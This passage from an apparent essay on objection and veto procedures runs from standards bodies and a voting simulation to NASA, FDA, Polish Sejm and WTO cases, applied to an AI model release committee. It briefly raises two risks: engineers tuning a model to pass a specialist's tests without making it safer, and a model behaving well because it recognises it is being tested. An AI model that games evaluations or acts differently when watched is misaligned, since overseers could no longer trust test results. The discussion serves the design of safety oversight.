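The GDPR is strictest about vague objections, as the regulators in the Twitter case found. An objection fails if it doesn't show what risk the draft poses, even if it has some merit. ASTM requires objectors to give a statement but has no separate test of its quality, so the subcommittee needs a two-thirds vote to dismiss even a poorly supported objection. An IETF chair can ask the objector to clarify. The animal research rule accepts vague objections, which do little harm because an objection only leads to a meeting.

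That suggests the standard of proof for an objection should rise with the power it gives the member who raises it. A member who can't yet say what troubles her about a model could still ask for a discussion, but she would have to name the harm before she could hold up the release.

ASTM has the most exact rule for repeated objections. If a negative vote gives the same reasons as one the subcommittee has already dismissed, the subcommittee's chair can recommend not considering them again. The minutes must show how the subcommittee dealt with the original objection, and the main committee still has to uphold the dismissal. Resnick suggests that a chair who keeps hearing one objection should state it aloud, say how the group answered it, and ask whether anyone has a different one. The EU procedures end in a binding decision, which closes the dispute for that draft or medicine. The animal research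 regulation doesn't stop a member from demanding a full review of every study on the list, which a committee with hundreds of studies a year might find burdensome.

Under every procedure in the table, an objection is judged by its reasons, not by the objector's sincerity, so a rival's employee who finds a real defect gets the same hearing as a worried colleague. The animal research rules do bar members with a conflicting interest from reviewing a study. Rough consensus protects a group from someone who recruits supporters, since they don't strengthen an objection unless they add reasons. It offers less protection against one skilled person who invents a new technical problem each week. A time limit would help with that. So would the power to make objectors pay damages, as the UK risked having to do in *Synthon*, but that threat would also frighten honest objectors who weren't sure they were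 right.

The people who dismiss objections can act in bad faith too. The IETF and ASTM both require an explanation for overruling an objector. ASTM also records the vote and the reasons in the minutes and notifies the objector. A majority eager to launch can still give an explanation with no substance, but an outsider who reads the minutes later will see that.

### A veto that depends on a new measurement

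O'Hare (2026), in *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule*, tested another kind of judge in a computer simulation. In the simulation, several organisations apply the same published rule, such as a limit on the voltage a transistor may carry in a spacecraft. Each organisation has private test records showing that the rule is wrong for some of that organisation's parts, and none wants to share them. A small neural network contains the rule, and the organisations propose changes to it. In a pilot with three simulated parties, O'Hare had them decide on changes by majority, by unanimity and by veto.

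Under majority rule, a change that harmed one party passed with the votes of the two it didn't affect. When two parties wanted opposite corrections, each correction passed in turn, so the rule kept switching and the last correction stood.

Requiring unanimity blocked good changes and let bad ones through. When the records contained errors, a mistaken party blocked a correct change in 32 of 200 randomly generated cases. In another case, two parties' evidence conflicted, and the only limit all three would accept lay in a range that one of them had never tested. All three voted for it, and it broke as many cases as it fixed. Their agreement meant little because none of them had the relevant evidence.

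A veto based on private records had the same gap, since it protected a party only in the ranges that party had tested. It also revealed confidential information. One party made nine proposals and used the pattern of another party's vetoes to estimate that party's confidential limit at about 37, when the true figure was 38. In a related test, a party that lied about its own parts got past everyone's veto because the false value was still an improvement on making no change.

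A similar leak can happen on a release committee. If a company can resubmit a model as often as it likes, its engineers can learn from each veto what the cybersecurity specialist tests for. They could then change the model to pass her tests without making it much safer. To guard against this, she would have to change some of her tests for each resubmission.

O'Hare then added the condition that a veto stood only if an independent test house re-measured the disputed cases and confirmed the problem. This resolved the conflicts in the simulation, and the parties had to reveal only 1 to 13 records. Voting no longer decided who was right about the facts, and a party that was wrong couldn't block a change for long.

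But O'Hare points out that this version was bound to work, because the simulated test house always reported the truth. A real one would make mistakes. If it were wrong a tenth of the time, it would be expected to uphold about 3 of the 32 mistaken vetoes and reject one sound veto in ten. The study is also a pilot by a single author at a consultancy, using invented data. It shows how each voting rule can go wrong, but not how often that would happen with real organisations.

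In O'Hare's final design, a neutral body checks each proposed change instead of putting it to a vote. It uses a reference set of cases that no party chose and whose correct answers the body knows. He knows of no application for which such a set exists, and he considers building one the hardest step for an institution.

Some objections to an AI model suit this approach well. Within days, outside testers could check the cybersecurity specialist's claim about split requests. But a rule that upheld only confirmed objections would always dismiss the worry that a model behaves well in tests because it recognises them, even when the worry was justified.

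## What happened when objectors were overruled, and when one member could block?

An overruled objection usually becomes famous only if a disaster follows. Suppose managers overrule 200 safety objections, of which 10 were right and led to accidents. All 10 accidents get an inquiry, but people remember only 5 of the other 190 cases. Someone who studies those 15 cases will conclude that overruled objectors are right about 67% of the time, when they were right in only 5% of all 200 cases.

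Histories of vetoes are misleading in a different way. If a committee blocks a dangerous model, nobody sees the harm it would have done, so a successful veto looks like a pointless delay. People remember the vetoes that paralysed a country or an institution instead.

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) examined what the US drug regulator, the FDA, did after all its advisory committee votes on drugs between 2010 and 2021. The agency almost always approved a drug after a vote in favour, but it also approved one after about a third of the votes against. Of the drugs approved after a vote against, only aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, is well known outside medicine.

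### *Challenger*

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, recommended against launching *Challenger* the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of each booster, and the engineers feared that cold would make them too stiff to seal in time. Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch. On earlier flights, the O-rings had never been colder than 53°F (12°C).

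The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, reconstructed the telephone conference in which Thiokol changed its mind. Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, advised against launching below 53°F. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, disputed his reasoning. One of them, George Hardy, said he was appalled but wouldn't recommend a launch against the contractor's advice, so at that point Thiokol had a veto in practice.

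Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer and muted its line, but the discussion lasted thirty. About ten engineers and four managers took part. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued hard against launching, and Boisjoly testified that no engineer spoke in favour. The most senior manager then said they had to make a management decision, and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers decided among themselves. "I was never asked nor polled," Boisjoly said. Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launch. Stanley Reinartz, who managed the shuttle office at Marshall, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

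Lund explained that Thiokol had always had to show that its boosters were ready, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". When somebody asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he couldn't. He had been trying to get the relevant data since October. Someone also pointed out that hot gas had leaked past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F, so cold couldn't be the only cause. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, observed that nobody could have proved, even in principle, that all six joints would fail, because only one of them did.

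The objection also got weaker as it moved up the hierarchy. At about five the next morning, Reinartz and a colleague told Marshall's director that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the weather and that the matter was resolved. He took this to mean that everyone now agreed. The officials who made the final decision to launch heard nothing about the objection. After the accident, when it was easy to say so, the launch director said he would have stopped the launch if he had known.

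The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position, at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. *Power to Explore*, a NASA history of Marshall, notes that the Commission's interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident. The sociologist Diane Vaughan challenged it in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), arguing that the managers had mostly followed the rules. Over several years, engineers and managers had found damaged O-rings after flights, explained the damage and accepted it, until they no longer treated it as a warning. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People in that culture expected objectors to bring solid data, and Thiokol's charts didn't show a clear link between cold and damage. Hardy's testimony fits her account, since he said the argument had been much like those at earlier reviews.

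The two accounts suggest different remedies. If the Commission was right, the engineers needed a way to get their objection past managers who wanted to please a customer. But even an honest panel might have approved the launch if Vaughan was right, because its members would have shared the lowered standard.

Neither account makes *Challenger* a good argument for a minority veto, although people often use it as one. The objectors were probably a majority. If all fourteen people in the Utah meeting had voted, and the engineers had voted as Boisjoly described their views, most would have opposed the launch. He acknowledged, however, that some colleagues later said they would have supported it.

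### *Columbia* and the right to take a dispute higher

In January 2003, a piece of foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle *Columbia* during launch and hit its left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers didn't pursue them. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, drafted an email calling this decision wrong and close to irresponsible, but never sent it to his superiors. The shuttle broke apart on its return, and seven more astronauts died. The accident board found that engineers again had to prove that the situation was unsafe.

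NASA then gave its engineering and safety authorities more independence from project managers. It also wrote a formal dissent procedure into its rules for managing space flight programmes. A person who disagrees with a decision can accept it or ask a higher manager to review it. If there is time, the two sides write down which facts they agree on, where they differ and what each recommends. The dissenter can appeal as far as the head of the agency.

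This procedure lets later engineers in Rocha's position make a named person answer them, and that person can't later claim not to have known. It doesn't give the engineers a veto. It also begins only when somebody asks for it, so an engineer who writes an email but doesn't send it would still go unheard.

### An override on the record

In June 2006, senior NASA officials overruled two colleagues before the shuttle flight STS-121. They disagreed about the ice-frost ramps, pieces of foam on the fuel tank that could break off and hit the shuttle. NASA had formally rated the risk as "probable/catastrophic". According to Spaceflight Now, STS-121 was the first shuttle flight with a system in the "unacceptable risk" category.

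Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, and Chris Scolese, its chief engineer, voted "no-go" because they wanted to redesign the ramps first. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* reports that O'Connor did so partly to make sure the decision went to the administrator, Michael Griffin. Engineers at Marshall had doubts too, and predicted four losses of foam from the ramps on this flight alone, according to NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006).

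Griffin decided to launch and publicly explained why. He disagreed with the "probable/catastrophic" rating, according to *Safety chief, top engineer discuss shuttle decision* (Harwood, 2006). He also argued that foam damage would threaten the shuttle but not its crew, who could wait on the International Space Station while NASA worked out a repair or a rescue. "I do not see this as being a crew loss situation," he said in *NASA Chief Michael Griffin's STS-121 Flight Rationale Explained*. He preferred risking the vehicle on this flight to rushing later flights before the shuttle retired. NASA also had no safer ramp ready to install. Spaceflight Now reports that in a wind tunnel test, a large chunk of a redesigned ramp blew off, while the old design shed only a little foam.

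O'Connor and Scolese wrote by hand on the flight certificate that they didn't oppose Griffin's decision, because the crew would have somewhere to shelter (Harwood, 2006, *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew*). In a joint statement, they repeated that they would have redesigned the ramps first but believed the crew could return safely (O'Connor and Scolese, 2006, *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery*). Their votes therefore worked like "against" votes under the *k*-veto rule, which record a doubt without stopping the proposal. Both men worked for Griffin, which may have affected how far they were willing to press their objections.

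The shuttle *Discovery* flew in July and landed safely, but this says little about who had judged the risk better. Suppose the objectors thought there was a 1 in 20 chance of losing the shuttle and Griffin thought it was 1 in 200. Someone who considered the two estimates equally likely before the flight should afterwards give the objectors' estimate a probability of:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.995) ≈ 49 per cent

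One safe flight changes that person's estimate by about one percentage point. The case is more useful as an example of how to overrule somebody. A named official made the decision, answered the objection his colleagues had raised, and left their votes on the record so that a later inquiry could find them.

### Bringing *Starliner* home empty

In 2024, NASA had to decide whether two astronauts should return to Earth in Boeing's *Starliner*, the spacecraft that had taken them to the space station. It had launched on 5 June for a test of eight to fourteen days and lost manoeuvrability as it approached the station. Boeing said it was confident the capsule could bring the crew back. NASA sent the capsule home without them in September, and they returned in another company's spacecraft the following March.

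The capsule landed safely, though it had a further propulsion failure, according to NASASpaceflight (2026). The safe landing doesn't mean NASA was wrong to block the return, because NASA had to decide with what it knew in August, and a capsule that loses part of its propulsion and still lands safely isn't good evidence that the risk was acceptable.

NASA's investigation criticized how people had argued more than what they decided. In February 2026, NASA classified the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Administrator Jared Isaacman said the agency had let its wish for two companies able to carry astronauts influence engineering and operational decisions. KQ2 reports that disagreements over how to bring the crew home became unprofessional, and that one employee described yelling in meetings. NASA had declined to declare a mishap at the time. Safety officials quoted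 in *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* said this caused confusion within the agency.

NASA could not simply wait, as a release committee can, because the astronauts were already in orbit and keeping them there also carried risks. Anyone who blocked the return had to propose another way home. A committee deciding whether to withdraw a model from hospitals that already depend on it would be in a similar position.

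### Silence before Artemis II

Before NASA sent four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, its leaders asked whether anyone objected. The mission, Artemis II, used the Orion capsule, whose heat shield had lost chunks of charred material on an uncrewed flight in 2022. NASA took about 200 samples from that shield to find the cause, then decided to fly the same design with a crew, on a different path through the atmosphere.

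Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and NASA research scientist, objected, saying NASA should first test the new path without a crew. According to Scientific American, Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, had taken part in NASA's review of the damage and thought the agency had done enough work. NASA invited Camarda to a meeting at its headquarters on 8 January. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, Camarda writes that he was not going to be allowed to present his case, and that Isaacman opened the meeting by declaring the decision final. Berger (2026), in *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?*, reports that Isaacman expressed "full confidence" in the shield after briefings with senior leaders and a half-day review of NASA's findings with outside experts.

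An independent team had reviewed the Orion heat shield earlier. Its chair, Paul Hill, said that two people at first strongly opposed flying it, but that the team agreed unanimously on every conclusion after "arguing sentence by sentence". In *After critics decry Orion heat shield decision*, Hill credits the depth of NASA's testing and the openness of its engineers. If he is right, evidence changed the two people's minds, and their agreement is worth more than that of a tired juror who gives in on the seventh vote. However, the account comes from Hill rather than from the two people themselves.

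NASA polled "go" at its flight readiness review on 12 March, according to its *Artemis II Flight Readiness Polls Go to Proceed Toward April Launch* (2026). An official asked for concerns, and the group sat in silence to give people time to speak. "There were none," said John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission's management team, in KWBU's *Artemis II leaders unanimously vote to move forward with mission in April* (2026).

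Reinartz had also asked for objections in 1986 and heard none. The pause in 2026 was a better invitation to speak than his question at the end of a long night, but it came two months after the administrator had reportedly called the heat shield decision final. Camarda had no vote. The silence during the pause shows that nobody present wanted to reopen the question, but not that nobody had doubts.

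Honeycutt also said that his team was careful not to give numerical odds for the mission because it had so little data. That was reasonable, but Boisjoly's lack of numbers had counted against him. A committee should be equally tolerant of missing numbers from both sides.

The astronauts returned safely on 10 April. NASA (2026) reported that the shield had lost much less material than in 2022 and that its performance matched ground tests. *SLS Raumschiff ORION Update-74* reports that Hill, who also sits on NASA's safety advisory panel, counted about nine damaged places, compared with more than 100 on the earlier flight. The shield's condition is much better evidence than a safe landing alone, because engineers could compare it with their predictions. It supports NASA's analysis of the shield but doesn't settle Camarda's complaint that NASA should have obtained this evidence before putting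 people on board.

### Aducanumab: overruling advisers on a different question

The advisers' votes didn't bind the FDA, so it could approve aducanumab after they had rejected the evidence for it. Biogen, the drug's maker, had stopped two large trials in 2019 because they seemed likely to fail. It then analysed further data and found that patients on a high dose had declined more slowly than those on a placebo in one trial but not in the other. In November 2020, the advisory committee voted on four questions.

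| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the positive trial, taken alone, strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does a small earlier trial support this? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Is it reasonable to treat the positive trial as the main evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 by a different route, its accelerated procedure, which requires only that a drug for a serious disease have an effect "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. Aducanumab removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, and the FDA decided that this effect met the standard. It noted how few treatments patients had, and required Biogen to run another trial.

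Three members of the committee resigned. The agency had given reasons, but they addressed whether removing amyloid was likely to help patients, a question it had never put to the committee. Griffin had answered his colleagues' objection, whereas the FDA bypassed its advisers' objection. Changing the legal basis for an approval can be legitimate, but the agency could have asked the committee to meet again.

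Staff from two House of Representatives committees investigated the approval process and reported in December 2022 that it was "rife with irregularities". They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in one year. The agency and the company had also prepared the advisers' briefing document together. Advisers may vote freely and still be poorly informed if their evidence comes from people who want approval, though these advisers weren't persuaded.

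Nobody knows whether the approval was a mistake for patients. Biogen dropped the drug in 2024, citing commercial reasons, and ended the trial that might have shown whether it worked. A similar drug, lecanemab, has since modestly slowed patients' decline in a large trial, which gives some support to the FDA's view of amyloid. The House investigators' criticism of the procedure did not depend on whether the drug worked.

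### The liberum veto

One deputy could end a session of the Sejm, the parliament of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, and cancel everything the session had already agreed. This power became known as the liberum veto. The Sejm had long tried to reach general agreement, but deputies who objected usually gave way under pressure from the others. In 1652, the deputy Władysław Siciński objected to extending the session and left Warsaw. His colleagues couldn't persuade him to change his mind, and the speaker treated his objection as binding.

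In 1669 a deputy ended a session before its time was up, and in 1688 another ended one before the deputies had elected a speaker. About a third of the roughly 150 sessions between 1573 and 1763 passed no laws. During the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, only one session passed any.

The liberum veto was cheap to exploit. To stop a tax for the Polish army, a foreign government would have had to bribe about half the deputies under majority rule, but only one under the veto. Prussia, Russia, France and Austria all found deputies willing to cooperate, as did rich Polish nobles. Because a single objection undid a whole session's work, someone who disliked one law could threaten to block all the others unless it was dropped.

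Polish nobles could also get around the veto by forming a confederation, a temporary league whose parliament decided by majority. The veto had stopped the state from defending itself, but when Russia, Prussia and Austria took large parts of the country in 1772 and wanted the Sejm's consent, their Polish allies used a confederation so that no deputy could veto the partition.

Historians disagree about how much harm the rule did. Władysław Konopczyński, who published a history of the liberum veto in 1918, blamed it for paralysing the parliament. Others see it more as a symptom, and point to powerful neighbours and nobles whose private armies rivalled the king's. The economist Dalibor Roháč (2008) argues that requiring unanimity made sense while the Commonwealth was religiously divided, because no group could use the state against another. Calhoun also cited Poland in defence of vetoes, observing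 that its government had lasted two centuries. Reformers abolished the veto in 1791. Russia invaded the next year, and by 1795 the country no longer existed. It is hard to blame the veto alone, since neighbours that had profited from it also attacked once it was gone.

### Empty seats at the World Trade Organization

A veto over appointments can disable an institution without anyone voting on its decisions. The WTO's Appellate Body is supposed to have seven judges, three of whom hear each appeal. Member countries appoint the judges by consensus, so any one country can block an appointment. The United States opposed the reappointment of one judge in 2016, and from 2017 it blocked every new appointment. In December 2019, the number of judges fell below three, and the body could no longer hear new appeals. The last judge's term ended a year later.

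The US said it was blocking appointments because the judges missed their deadlines, reviewed facts they should have left alone, treated their own rulings as binding precedents, and created obligations that countries had never agreed to. Some other members shared parts of this criticism. In 2019, New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, drew up principles to address the complaints, but the US rejected them and said that members first had to understand why the judges had ignored the existing rules. No one had the power to decide whether that was a good enough reason to keep blocking appointments. About 130 members have since asked to start filling the seats, and the US has refused more than 80 times.

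By vetoing appointments to the appeals body, the US also undid much of the 1994 reform, which had stopped a losing country from blocking a ruling on its own. A ruling still can't take effect while an appeal is pending, and with no judges to hear it, an appeal stays pending indefinitely. Any losing country can therefore block a ruling by appealing it.

Some members, including the EU, China and Canada, agreed in 2020 to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators. The arrangement works only between members that have joined it.

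A company's safety committee could fail in the same way. Suppose its rules require the biological weapons specialist's approval to release certain models, and she leaves. If any director can block her replacement, that director can stop the release of all those models without objecting to any of them. If the rules instead let the committee approve the models without her, an executive who wants a launch has a reason to keep her seat empty.

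### Comparing the cases with a committee of seven

| Case | Who decided | Could one objector block? | If nobody agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Challenger* | Thiokol's managers, then NASA | The company could in practice; an engineer couldn't | No launch |
| STS-121 | NASA's administrator | No | No launch |
| Aducanumab | The FDA | No | No sales |
| Polish Sejm | The deputies, with the king and senators | Yes | Old laws stayed, and new taxes failed |
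| Appellate Body | All WTO members | Yes | Seats stayed empty |
| Committee of seven | Its members | Depends on the quota | No release |

The two blocking cases involved far more members than a safety committee has. If each member has a 1 per cent chance of using a veto for a bad reason on any given question, the chance that at least one will do so is 82 per cent in an assembly of 170 and 7 per cent on a committee of seven. Deputies and countries also had their own interests to protect, and the WTO can't exclude the United States for that reason. A safety committee can exclude people with a stake in a rival company.

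The Sejm and the committee of seven differ even more in what happens when they fail to act. The Sejm's inaction left the country without an army it needed, while the committee's inaction keeps a product unreleased, which usually does less damage and sometimes prevents a great deal. The Polish experience is therefore a stronger warning against letting one member block the withdrawal of a dangerous model than against letting one member block a release.

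The spaceflight cases are closer to a safety committee in size and subject, since small groups of specialists had to interpret ambiguous tests before a deadline. But a launch endangers a few people for days, usually with their agreement, while a model may endanger millions without theirs for as long as copies of it exist. Griffin could overrule his colleagues partly because the crew had somewhere to shelter, and a company that publishes a model's weights can't offer the public anything similar.

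These cases don't show which quota is best. Majority rule would probably have stopped *Challenger* if the engineers had had votes, and most of the FDA's advisers rejected the evidence for aducanumab, so they didn't need a veto. Of the approvals described here, only STS-121 would clearly have had a different result under majority rule than under unanimity, and a single safe flight can't show which result was right. Even a complete record might not be enough to compare the rules. At the error rates calculated earlier, a committee that reviewed 100 unsafe models would expect to approve about three under majority rule and perhaps one or none under a three-member veto, and no company could risk releasing unsafe models to measure that difference.
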